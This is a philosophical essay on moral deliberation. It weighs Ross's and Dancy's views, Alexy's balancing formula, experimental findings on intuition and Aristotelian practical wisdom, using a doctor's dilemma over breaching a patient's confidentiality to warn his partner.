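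We can infer little from the speed of a judgment about whether it rests on reasons. An immediate verdict may still depend on a principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar consists of rules. Habit can also make a judgment immediate. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), an article on medical decisions, describes a health professional who saves a life at the cost of minor, temporary suffering. If asked to justify weighing life above discomfort, she might not know what to say, although there are excellent reasons for it.

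### Dancy's holism

Ross holds that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons have to be this constant. According to his holism about reasons, a feature that favours an act in one case may make no difference in another and may count against the act in a third.

Dancy explains this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* with an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose someone believes that a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision. For them, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. It is no longer any reason to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one that other evidence outweighs. Reasons for action can change in the same way. That an act is illegal is usually a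 reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for someone who wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life. In the debate's leading example, which Cullity and Holton (2002) discuss in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, enjoyment normally counts in favour of an act but a sadist's enjoyment counts against it.

The doctor's case contains a feature of this kind. The fact that news will frighten someone is normally a reason not to tell them. Here, however, fear would lead the partner to take precautions, so it is one reason for the doctor to speak.

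Holists distinguish reasons from the background conditions that affect them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an appreciative audience allows a joke's humour to be a reason for telling it, a sombre mood that needs lifting strengthens that reason, and the joke's offensiveness may cancel it. According to the encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons*, a promise made under coercion may likewise give no reason to keep it.

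A holist could therefore argue that the doctor faces no conflict. On this view, the patient's wish for secrecy normally gives the doctor a reason to keep quiet, but it gives none once the patient is using secrecy to keep his partner in danger. Ross would say that the duty of confidentiality remains but the danger outweighs it. His view better explains why a doctor who warns the partner should still not reveal how the patient caught the disease, since the patient's wish for secrecy still counts.

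### Whether principles are dispensable

In *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, Kuusela quotes Dancy's conclusion that "morality has no need for principles at all". Each of Ross's principles identifies a feature that always counts in the same direction. Dancy argues that if features need not always count the same way, the possibility of moral thought cannot depend on such principles. Dancy allows that a few features may in fact always count the same way.

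Dancy thinks experience has some use. He compares knowing what cruelty can do to an act with knowing the word "and", which has different functions in "two and two make four" and in "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker knows a range of uses without having a formula that covers them all. Dancy gives principles the modest role of a sort of checklist that reminds people how important a feature can be. Clouser and Gert thought that amounting to a checklist was a serious fault in the four principles, but Dancy thinks a principle should be nothing more.

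Rebecca Stangl, whose objections Kuusela tries to answer, doubts that reminders are enough, because almost any feature can matter in some circumstances. Even folding one's hands three times in an hour could be an act of bravery. A reminder that honesty can matter therefore gives little reason to think that it matters in the present case, yet people who appeal to honesty usually mean that it does.

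A more direct reply to Dancy is that a principle can include its own conditions. "Keep your promises, unless someone forced you to make them or they require you to do wrong" allows a promise to count in some cases and not in others, but it is still a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that Kant held a view of this type. Kant arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act if pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Whether happiness counts would then depend on the context, as holists claim, even though the theory is based entirely on principles.

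Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness were simply pleasure without malice, for example, it would be no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious.

The reply succeeds against the inference from holism alone. Cullity and Holton distinguish the claim that reasons vary from the claim that no finite set of exceptionless principles links descriptions of acts to moral verdicts. They point out that philosophers have accepted either without the other. To conclude from holism that principles are dispensable, Dancy needs to show that nobody could list the conditions on which reasons depend, or that people do not need such a list. McKeever and Ridge argue that a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if a limited number of considerations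 affected one another in regular ways. Some critics respond that McKeever and Ridge expect too much of wise people, who may well fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

Selim Berker has raised a further difficulty for particularists who also deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. He asks what it means, without such a formula, to say that a feature "counts in favour" of an act. Ross also rejected general rules for weighing duties, but he has an answer, because he defined a pro tanto duty as an act that would be one's actual duty if it had no other morally significant feature. Dancy cannot easily borrow this definition, because on his view a feature may count differently alone than it does alongside other features.

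*Reasons and Moral Principles* (Väyrynen 2018) places Ross between philosophers such as Kant and Mill, who believed in principles about what people ought to do overall, and particularists, who give no fundamental role even to principles about what counts for or against an act. The dispute between Ross and Dancy makes less difference to the doctor than one might expect. Unless the patient's wish has lost all its force, there are reasons on both sides, and both philosophers leave him to judge which are stronger.

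### The charge that balancing is arbitrary

Henry Richardson objects that judgments of weight are too subjective for people to solve moral problems together. He would rather make the norms more precise. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* reports his view that talk of balancing "tends to mask the real reasons at work" and provides "an excuse for laziness". If two doctors disagree about whether confidentiality weighs more, neither has a standard for showing that the other is mistaken. Jürgen Habermas made the same charge against courts, arguing that judges weigh arbitrarily or by unreflective custom because there are no rational standards for weighing.

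*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* replies that Richardson's complaint applies only to intuitive balancing, in which people offer no reasons for ranking one value above another. In deliberative balancing they do offer reasons. Suppose parents refuse, on religious grounds, a safe and unburdensome treatment without which their child will certainly die. One can argue against the refusal that the harm is as serious as any could be, that the treatment demands very little, and that parents have a responsibility to protect their children. Anyone who hears these reasons can also see what would change the conclusion, such as a treatment that was painful and unlikely to work.

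The article adds that Richardson accepts balancing when a single principle calls for it, as when a surgeon applying "do no harm" compares an operation's harms with its benefits. But the surgeon may have to compare death, loss of movement, changes in behaviour and financial cost, which have no common scale either. This is a good argument against accepting balancing within one principle while dismissing balancing between principles as arbitrary, but it does not show that either is rational.

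Giving reasons does not guarantee agreement. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) concerned whether to breach a patient's confidence because of a credible death threat. The judges of California's highest court heard full arguments and still disagreed about whether the threat outweighed confidentiality.

### Conditions for overriding a principle

Beauchamp and Childress try to discipline balancing by setting conditions that a person must meet before infringing one norm to satisfy another. Later editions of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* give six:

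1. The person can offer good reasons for acting on the overriding norm rather than the infringed one.
2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success.
3. There is no morally preferable alternative.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The person has minimised its bad effects.
6. The person has treated everyone affected impartially.

These conditions would improve the doctor's decision. The second requires him to ask whether the partner could act on the warning. Under the third, he must try persuasion again if it might still work in time. The fourth favours warning the partner through an agency that withholds the patient's name, and the fifth requires the doctor to tell the patient beforehand and continue to care for him. Under the sixth, the doctor should ask whether he would do the same to a patient he liked.

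Most of these conditions govern how to override a norm once someone has decided which norm should give way. The first condition is the main guide to that decision, but it requires good reasons without identifying them. The conditions become more demanding if we also apply them to silence, which infringes the duty to protect the partner. If the doctor stays silent to keep future patients coming to clinics, he should ask whether one doctor's silence has a realistic prospect of achieving that. Ross's doubt about the influence of single broken promises suggests that it may not. If the doctor stays silent because of what he owes this patient, the second condition is easy to satisfy, because silence certainly keeps the confidence.

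### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy answers Habermas by trying to show that balancing has a rational structure. His basic rule is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. To apply it, a judge grades two things as light, moderate or serious: how much the measure interferes with the first principle, and how much the second would suffer without the measure. Alexy gives the grades the values 1, 2 and 4. If I₁ is the first grade and I₂ the second, the weight of the first principle in the case is

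W = I₁ / I₂

If W is greater than 1, the first principle prevails and the measure is unjustified. If W is less than 1, the second prevails and the measure is justified. If W equals 1, the result is a stalemate.

One of Alexy's examples is a German law that required tobacco companies to print health warnings on their products. The Federal Constitutional Court considered this a minor interference with the companies' freedom to do business, so I₁ is 1. The danger to health is serious, so I₂ is 4. W is therefore 1/4, which means the law is justified. Alexy says that a total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference. With that grade, W would be 4/4, or 1, so the formula would not settle whether a ban was justified.

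He also discusses a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court had ordered the magazine to pay damages, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. The first insult appeared among obviously silly nicknames and did the officer at most moderate harm, so W was at least 4/2, and the magazine owed no damages for it. The second was a serious attack on his dignity, so both sides were rated 4, and the court let the award of damages stand.

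The complete formula includes two more factors. A is the importance of a principle in general, apart from the case, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

R is 1 for an assumption that is certain, 1/2 for one that is plausible, and 1/4 for one that is merely not evidently false.

In the doctor's case, let the first principle be confidentiality and the second the prevention of harm, and suppose they are equally important in general. Warning the partner directly seriously interferes with the patient's confidentiality. Sending the warning through an agency that conceals the patient's name might make the interference moderate. The harm to the partner would be serious, and we can vary how reliable the evidence of danger is.

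| Measure | Evidence of danger | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct warning | Certain | 4 / 4 = 1 | Stalemate |
| Agency warning | Certain | 2 / 4 = 1/2 | Warn |
| Direct warning | Plausible | 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2 | Keep the confidence |
| Agency warning | Plausible | 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1 | Stalemate |
| Direct warning to Mr K's wife, at light risk | Certain | 4 / 1 = 4 | Keep the confidence |

The calculation makes it easier to locate a disagreement. A colleague who thinks the partner will guess the patient's identity anyway should grade the agency's warning as serious, which turns the second row into another stalemate. But the formula does not determine which doctor's grade is right. Alexy accepts this and writes that the real premises are judgments about degrees, not numbers, so balancing depends on judgments just as subsumption does. He also thinks judges can compare very different interests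 because they share the constitution's point of view, but doctors have no document with comparable authority.

The result also depends on the spacing of the numbers. If the three grades were worth 1, 2 and 3, the fourth row would come to 2 / (3 × 1/2), or 4/3, and the doctor should keep the confidence, even though no judgment about the patient or the partner had changed. Alexy prefers values that double because he believes that rights resist interference increasingly strongly as it becomes more severe. That may be true, but it is another judgment of weight. If the grades only rank interferences and do not measure them, it is unclear what multiplying them means. *On Apples and Oranges*, a contribution to the legal debate about balancing, considers whether Alexy's scale comes closer to ranking interferences or measuring them.

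*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that in constitutional law a measure is disproportionate only if its interference with a right outweighs its benefit. In a stalemate, when the two are equal, the legislature may therefore go ahead. The GMC's guidance gives the doctor similar discretion by saying that he "may" warn the partner. But the doctor still has to choose, whereas a court can leave the choice to the legislature.

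Finer grades would produce fewer ties. Alexy proposes nine, from very light to very serious, with values that double from 1 to 256. He stops at nine because people could not understand a description such as "seriously slightly moderate", and so could not justify using it. With nine grades, the doctor's decision could depend entirely on whether a direct warning is a very serious breach or a moderately serious one.

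The weight of a reason can also depend on which of his five options the doctor is comparing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle from Frances Kamm about someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café and passes a child in a burning building. The person may stand by rather than suffer severe burns rescuing the child, but may not stand by rather than keep the promise, even though the child's life matters far more than the promise. The explanation may be that avoiding burns is a strong reason to stand by instead of attempting the rescue, but no reason to stand by instead of walking to the café. Similarly, confidentiality gives the doctor a strong reason to prefer persuasion to a direct warning, but no reason to prefer silence to persuasion, since both keep the patient's secret, and a single score for confidentiality would hide this difference.

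### Order effects among philosophers

If judgments of weight are unavoidable, it matters how reliable they are. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman investigated this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave moral scenarios in varying orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 other academics and nearly 1,400 people outside academia.

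In some of the scenarios, a runaway rail vehicle is about to kill five people. In one version, somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In another, somebody stops it by pushing a person into its path. Participants rated how good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two acts the same, while those who saw the diversion first were more likely to rate pushing as worse. The order of the cases doesn't affect which act is worse, but it influenced the philosophers' ratings about as much as everyone else's.

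It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. This raises a difficulty for Ross's view that principles are certain and verdicts are not, although that principle is not on his list.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The delay did not reduce the effects of order and framing on their judgments, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question were no less susceptible.

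Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued from such findings that nobody should trust a moral intuition without independent confirmation. Defenders of intuition reply that the effects are too small to support this. Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) reviewed studies of how wording and order influence moral judgments and estimated that about four in five judgments stay the same. The rail cases are also famous because they are difficult, and the experiments give no reason to think that reordering the questions would persuade anyone that torture for fun is acceptable. But the doctor's case is difficult too, so these replies offer only limited reassurance about it.

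Ross could add that he never claimed such judgments were reliable. He treated the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of science, and said we should reject those that conflict with convictions that better survive reflection. This advice is sensible but hard to follow here. If a person judges the diversion differently depending on what came before, at least one of the judgments is wrong, and the experiment does not show which. Abandoning intuition for deduction does not avoid the problem, since people test the norms in their major premises against cases like these.

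If the doctor has just treated someone whose partner never warned them, he may find the danger more vivid than he would after a complaint about a breach of privacy. As a precaution, he could at least think the case through from the patient's side and then from the partner's, and ask a colleague who has not heard his opinion to do the same.

### How intuition answers the four questions

Intuition gives one verdict in many cases where deduction gives two, and the doctor can use it to choose among all five options. But it may give no verdict, since a doctor may think about the patient and the partner for a week and still find that neither duty seems weightier.

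Whether a doctor can give a reason beyond his verdict depends on the kind of intuition he uses. He gives none if he simply sees that he should warn the partner. If he weighs his duties, he can cite the permanence of the infection and the partner's ignorance of it, but he has no further reason for thinking that these weigh enough to justify breaking the patient's trust.

On Ross's view, a duty such as keeping a promise counts in every case where it arises, but the verdict can vary because rightness depends on everything about an act. If the doctor warns this partner but not the next, he should be able to name a difference between the cases. A holist must accept that the difference could be almost anything, which makes it easier to excuse an inconsistent decision.

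Someone who disagrees with the doctor can check the facts, how he graded each interest, and whether he would reach the same opinion if he considered them in a different order. Even if his opinion passes these tests, an equally careful colleague may still think that the patient's trust matters more. Ross would tell each of them to act on their considered opinion and remember that it might be wrong.

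## Practical wisdom

Ross borrowed Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. Aristotle was describing people whose upbringing and experience have taught them what to look for, an ability he called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

### Ethics in outline

Aristotle warns in *Book 2* of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an account of how to act can only be an outline, because what is good for people is no more fixed than what is healthy for them. Accounts of particular cases are even less exact, so people have to work out for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and ships' navigators do. An outline still helps by showing, for example, that courage lies between running from everything, which makes someone a coward, and fearing nothing, which makes someone reckless.

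The right point in between is hard to find. Aristotle observes later in *Book 2* that anyone can get angry, but it is difficult to be angry with the right person, to the right degree, at the right time, for the right reason and in the right way. Reasoning cannot determine in advance how far a person may stray before deserving blame, because that depends on the particulars, which we judge by perception.

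He advises people who are not yet good judges to steer away from the worse of two extremes and to distrust whatever is pleasant. They should also find out which way their inclinations pull them and lean the other way, as people do when straightening a bent stick. A doctor who hates confrontation should therefore be suspicious when silence starts to look like respect for the patient, and one who enjoys being decisive should be suspicious of the urge to speak up.

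### Equity

Aristotle's account of equity in *Book 5* concerns laws, but it also fits moral norms. Every law is universal, but universal statements about some matters cannot be correct. The legislator therefore enacts what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes go wrong. When the law's wording handles a case badly, an equitable person decides it as the legislator would have if present. Aristotle compares this with the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. He considers equity a kind of justice, and better than strict legal justice, because it corrects errors caused by the law's generality.

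An equitable park keeper would ask what the people who banned vehicles from the park would have said about Fuller's military truck. He would let it in, since they probably did not have war memorials in mind. Equity also helps with a rule against ever disclosing a diagnosis without consent, if the rule was meant to keep diagnoses from gossips and curious employers. It helps much less with the doctor's conflict. The GMC did foresee patients who refuse to tell their partners, and its guidance says that the doctor "may" warn the partner. Asking what the GMC would have said therefore tells him only that it wanted him to use his judgment.

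### Gadamer on application

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer drew on Aristotle's *phronesis* in *Truth and Method* (1960), his book about how people understand texts and traditions. Gadamer denied that a judge first understands a statute and then applies it. In his view, a judge who works out what an old statute requires in a new kind of case is still finding out what it means, so applying a norm completes its meaning.

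Gadamer contrasted practical wisdom with craft. A carpenter has a design for a table before he starts, and if poor wood forces him to depart from it, the table falls short of the design. But when a judge relaxes a law in an unusual case, the verdict is more just than the strict one would have been. Gadamer concluded that ideals such as courage or decency are not finished designs that we only need to copy.

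On this view, the doctor does not fully know what "keep confidences" requires until he has worked out what it requires in this case. That is plausible for the borderline question of whether an anonymous warning through an agency discloses the diagnosis. Whatever he and his colleagues conclude will make the norm more definite for the next case. But if applying a norm helps to fix its meaning, it is harder to explain how anyone could misapply it. Suppose another doctor told a patient's employer about an infection and claimed to be helping to define confidentiality. Gadamer would answer that the text and the tradition bind interpreters, and no medical tradition supports this doctor. In the first doctor's case, however, the tradition supports both the duty to keep confidences and the duty to warn.

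### Wisdom, cleverness and character

Aristotle defines practical wisdom in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* as a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good for human beings. It differs from science, which concerns what could not be otherwise, because nobody deliberates about such things. It also requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle thinks young people can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom because they have not lived long enough to become familiar with particulars.

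Wisdom also differs from cleverness, which is the ability to find effective means to any end. According to *Book 6*, cleverness is admirable if the end is noble and mere ruthlessness if it is bad. A practically wise person must be clever but also have a good end in view, and Aristotle thinks only good people see such ends reliably, because vice distorts how things look. A clever doctor whose main aim was to avoid complaints could identify the option with the least legal risk and carry it out smoothly without considering what would happen to the partner.

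Good intentions are not enough either. Aristotle compares someone with a naturally good disposition but no wisdom to a strong body that moves without sight and falls all the harder. A warm-hearted doctor, distressed by the partner's danger, might ring them at work and blurt out the news.

Practical wisdom includes deliberation. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. A person takes an end as given and works back, step by step, to something he can do now. Deliberation of this kind alone would be of little use to a doctor whose ends conflict. The British philosopher David Wiggins read Aristotle more generously, so that deliberating about what promotes an end includes working out what would count as achieving it. A couple who want a good holiday have to decide what a good holiday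 would be before they can book anything. Similarly, when a doctor wants to treat two people decently, most of his thinking will be about what decency requires.

Someone can also reach the right act by bad deliberation. If the doctor warns the partner because he has misread a test result and thinks the disease is far more contagious than it is, he may do the right thing, but he has not deliberated well. Aristotle cites with approval the saying that people should deliberate slowly and then act quickly.

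Aristotle's account is richer than Ross's, although both leave the last step to perception. Ross says little about how people become good judges, beyond growing maturity and careful reflection. For Aristotle, becoming a good judge also involves training feelings and desires. Jacobs (2023) writes that practical wisdom requires trained sensibility and habits of desire, together with fluency in a repertoire of ethical concepts. A doctor who has no word for "humiliating" may not notice that a warning would humiliate his patient. Practical wisdom also involves emotion, since a doctor who feels nothing on hearing about the partner has probably missed something.

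Practical wisdom also has a wider scope than the judgment Ross describes, which compares the duties present in one situation. Aristotle's wise person deliberates about what contributes to a good life as a whole. The doctor has to live with his decision and go on practising, and he can ask what sort of doctor he would become if he always decided this way.

### McDowell's argument against codes

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that nobody could write down a code that states what the wise person knows. Philosophers use the term "uncodifiability" for the claim that no finite set of rules, stated in non-moral terms, captures what morality requires.

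1. A virtuous person can reliably tell what situations require, and this ability is a kind of knowledge.
2. If the knowledge consisted of universal rules, the right verdict in each case would follow from the rules and the facts.
3. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would sooner or later give a verdict that struck us as wrong, even if we had not changed our minds about anything.
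4. So the knowledge does not consist of universal rules.
5. Someone may object that judgments are consistent and rational only if a rule that we can state guides them.
6. But even a person who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on a sense, shared with other people, of what counts as going on in the same way.
7. So the lack of a code does not show that the virtuous person's judgments are inconsistent or irrational.

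The first four steps are an argument for uncodifiability, and the last three defend it using Wittgenstein's regress of rules. The argument depends almost entirely on the third step. McDowell offers little support for that step beyond Aristotle's authority and the remark that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". Experience does favour it, since the list of exceptions to confidentiality is already long and nobody thinks it is complete. But a utilitarian can reply that a verdict may strike us as wrong and still be right. McDowell suspects that the demand for a decision procedure comes from a kind of vertigo, a fear that only shared human responses keep our judgments on track. Even if that explains why some people want utilitarianism to be true, it does not show that the theory is false.

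The appeal to Wittgenstein cannot make up for a weak third step, because it applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, and arithmetic has good rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Kantians could sleep easily" if the categorical imperative turned out to have the same status as a basic rule of logic.

McDowell then has to explain how a person without a ranking of concerns chooses between them. Suppose someone is looking forward to a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. She cares about her friends and enjoys parties, so either concern could move her. If she is virtuous, she sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact, the one that matters here, and goes to her friend. The salience of that fact explains why she acted on one concern rather than the other, and McDowell thinks we can understand this only by coming to see the situation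 somewhat as she does.

He adds that the salient reason "silences" the others rather than outweighing them. Once a courageous person sees that she must stand her ground, the danger no longer gives her any reason to run, although the size of the risk helped determine whether courage required her to stay. This distinguishes virtue from mere self-control, in which a person does the right thing while still feeling the pull of the alternative.

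Silencing explains temptation well but fits the doctor's conflict badly. Even if he comes to see the partner's danger as salient, the patient's trust still gives him reason to apologise to the patient and to reveal no more than he must. If the danger had silenced that trust, he would have neither reason. For a wise doctor, the danger might silence the thought that giving a warning would be awkward.

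### Whether moral terms need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attack this whole approach in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how factual information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. We learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide she was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first opinion.

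Jackson, Pettit and Smith question how anyone could learn to do this. Children hear adults call a limited number of acts "right" or "wrong", and then use the words for acts that nobody has discussed with them. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, children would have nothing to learn from the examples, and it would be a mystery that people agree about new cases as often as they do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern. If there is, a principle could describe it, at least in theory.

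McDowell's paper, published two decades earlier, contains a reply. He agrees that it is remarkable how far pupils get on so little teaching, but denies that a hidden formula would make it less remarkable, because we would then have to explain how a pupil guesses, from a handful of examples, a formula that no adult can state. It is simpler to say that teaching sharpens a sensitivity to similarities, which pupils can acquire because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers.

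A further reply is that kind acts may have nothing in common except being kind. Lending money, refusing to lend it and saying nothing can all be kind, and someone with no interest in kindness might see no reason to group them together. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if nothing at the descriptive level unites its instances. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that two acts cannot differ morally without also differing non-morally, so learners must ultimately be responding to non-moral features. Tsu concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* that their argument gives no compelling reason to abandon the shapelessness thesis.

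The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak version of that thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "kind". That is plausible, but even if it is true, someone who knew which acts were kind might later discover a pattern among them. On the strong version, there is no pattern to discover, and reflection on the meanings of words could hardly establish that.

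People's agreement about new cases probably has some basis in the facts, so the objection has some force against the strong version.

Yet people recognise faces and accents without being able to say how, and a moral pattern might be just as hard to state. A principle that described the pattern could then be a correct standard but useless for deciding what to do. Knowing that some formula covers his case would not help the doctor if the formula were too long for anyone to write.

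### What a wise doctor would do

A wise doctor would first find out why the patient refuses. A man who expects his partner to leave needs a different conversation from one who is afraid of being hit, or one who has never told anybody how he caught the disease. If the patient is ashamed, the doctor could help him work out what to say, or offer to see the couple together.

The doctor would then reason back from what he wants to achieve. The partner should know before running the risk again, and the patient should still have a doctor he is willing to see. This suggests setting a deadline of days, not months, and telling the patient plainly what will happen when it passes. If it passes, the doctor could ask a health agency to warn the partner, tell the patient himself that he has done so, and keep the next appointment open.

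Candace Vogler argues in *Phronesis* that people almost never have only two options. Researchers make it seem otherwise by treating "don't do A" as one option, when it covers countless different acts. She discusses Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe's case of a bride who puts on an unflattering wedding dress a few hours before the ceremony and asks her friend how she looks. The friend seems to have to choose between honesty and kindness. Vogler suggests replying "You look beautiful", which may well be true, because a happy bride can be beautiful in a dress that does not suit her.

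The reply works only if the bride doesn't ask specifically about the dress. Similarly, the doctor's inventiveness doesn't help if no proposal will move the patient. The wise doctor described above then warns the partner. But we could just as easily describe a wise doctor who keeps the secret and goes on trying to persuade the patient, and nothing in Aristotle's account of wisdom shows that this second doctor isn't truly wise. Choosing between the two descriptions requires the kind of weighing that Ross thought unavoidable.

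### Hursthouse on rules and dilemmas

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse accepts that both doctors might be wise. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), she defines a right act as what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Critics had complained that such a theory offers no rules. She replied that it offers "v-rules", because every virtue generates an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel".

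The v-rules give the doctor some help, especially the prohibitions that come from vices. It would be cowardly to stay silent to avoid a scene, and cruel to announce the diagnosis in a waiting room. Rebecca Stangl's work, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests why these prohibitions are more dependable than the rules that come from virtues. She argues that a vice always counts against an act, whereas a virtue such as mercy can sometimes help make an act wrong, when it leads a person to fail badly in justice. Because "cruel" and "cowardly" are themselves moral terms, a person needs judgment to apply the v-rules, so they are compatible with McDowell's claim about codes.

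Hursthouse thinks that wisdom dissolves many apparent conflicts between v-rules. Kindness may seem to forbid telling someone a hurtful truth, but a wise person may see that hiding that particular truth would not be kind. But in some dilemmas, she thinks, there are no moral grounds for favouring one act over the other. One of her examples is whether to have doctors keep an unconscious mother alive for another year or stop treatment now. Two virtuous people in the same position might decide differently, and both would act well. In tragic dilemmas, even a virtuous person cannot come through without a lasting stain on their life.

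McDowell allows in a note that there may not always be one right answer, and claims only that a virtuous person should be able to find it when there is one. This position is also attractive in practice because, if both choices are acceptable, a doctor who has thought carefully and warned the partner need not regard a colleague who would have stayed silent as careless or wicked.

The claim that a question has no single right answer carries a risk, because it is convenient to believe about any difficult question. The mother in Hursthouse's example has nothing more to gain or lose that would settle the matter. But the doctor's patient has a partner who may fall gravely ill, so a doctor who declares that case irresolvable may just have stopped thinking too soon.

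### Luco on overriding reasons

Luco is more optimistic about what wisdom can settle. *Practical Wisdom* starts from reasons pluralism, the theory that reasons for action fall into different types with no common measure. On this theory, some conflicts are so radical that there is no fact about what a person ought to do. Luco argues that the theory is still compatible with an "Override Principle", which would let people judge when a reason of one type overrides a reason of another. He treats this principle as part of practical wisdom. Aristotle's wise person orders their ends into a coherent system that makes a good life possible, and the Override Principle would be one criterion for ordering them.

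Luco is right that reasons without a common measure can still be comparable, as Chang argues about values. Cases are harder when more than one order would be coherent. A doctor could build a good professional life around never betraying a patient, or around never leaving anyone in avoidable danger. Both lives are coherent, so the doctor would need something more than coherence to choose between them.

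The appeal to a principle is also hard to reconcile with McDowell's view that wisdom cannot be codified. If wise people rely on an Override Principle that others could learn and apply, part of their wisdom can be codified. But if applying the principle takes wisdom, the doctor still has to make the judgment he hoped to avoid. Luco and Hursthouse may both be right about different cases, since wisdom may settle many conflicts between unlike reasons but leave some open.

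### The charge of circularity

Defining the right act as what a wise person would do is circular if a wise person is defined as one who does right acts. Aristotle saw this danger and says at the start of his discussion of wisdom that "act as the right rule dictates" is true but unhelpful, like telling a sick person to take whatever a skilled doctor would prescribe.

Hursthouse avoids the circularity by defining virtues independently of right acts, as the character traits people need in order to flourish. This makes the definition informative, but its content depends on what flourishing is, and people disagree about that almost as much as about right and wrong. It is also hard to see how facts about human flourishing could show whether this doctor should break this confidence.

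Another answer is that the wise person detects what is right rather than making it right. Aristotle calls the good person a "norm and measure" of what is noble and pleasant, and compares this person to a healthy one, to whom sweet things taste sweet. He also says that good people excel at seeing the truth, which suggests that there is a truth for them to see. This reading is no more circular than using a thermometer to measure the temperature. But we can check a thermometer against boiling water, and it is not obvious what we could check a wise person against.

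Hursthouse's definition also leaves open what someone should do in a situation that a wise person would have avoided. In an example of Vogler's, a best man arrives at the station with no wallet or phone, just before the last train that will get him and the rings to his brother's wedding. A stranger has left a coat on the bench with a ticket sticking out of the pocket. Vogler points out that the best man's bad reasoning began much earlier, when he decided to travel alone, on the day of the wedding, by the latest possible train. A wise person would not have been there, but the best man still has to decide whether to take the ticket.

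The American philosopher Robert Johnson based an objection on this kind of case. A habitual liar may be right to keep a written record of his lies to cure himself, although no honest person would characteristically do so. Hursthouse concedes that people trapped by their own wrongdoing may be unable to act well, even if one decision is better than another. The doctor's predicament may also result from his own earlier conduct. A wiser doctor might have explained the limits of confidentiality before the patient took the test. If this doctor promised complete secrecy instead, asking what the wiser doctor would do will not tell him how much that promise now counts.

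### Finding the wise and answering their critics

Even if wise people know what to do, the rest of us still have to identify them. Aristotle gives the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example and says we credit people with wisdom if they manage households or states well. He also advises paying attention to the unproved opinions of experienced and older people, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. Hursthouse observes that people who doubt their own judgment do ask someone whose character they admire.

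Judging people's wisdom by their track record works when the results of their advice are known. A ward sister whose advice has calmed a hundred angry families has earned some trust. The method works badly when results stay hidden. A doctor who warns a patient's partner, for example, may never learn whether the warning saved the partner or how many patients it frightened away. People can also easily mistake a clever, confident colleague for a wise one, particularly if they are not wise themselves. And they tend to find wisdom in those who agree with them, much as Sartre's student, in choosing a priest to consult, would have known what advice to expect.

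People who disagree with a wise person also deserve an explanation. McDowell describes how an argument about a hard case can reach the point where one speaker says "But don't you see?" He denies that the argument is then over, because the speaker can still describe the case in a new way or explain the point of the concept in dispute. These are appeals to reason even though they prove nothing. The doctor might ask a colleague to imagine the partner learning, a year from now, that everyone at the clinic had known, and this could change the colleague's mind without adding a premise.

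Vivid description can mislead as easily as it enlightens, though, and a colleague could reply with an equally moving story about a patient who never saw a doctor again. McDowell advises humility because selfish fantasy distorts how people see moral reality, which gives the doctor a good reason to listen. But the partner, the patient and a disciplinary panel will want more than his assurance that he looked hard. Aristotle's wise person gives reasons when deliberating and can put them on record, but can't record the final perception of what matters most.

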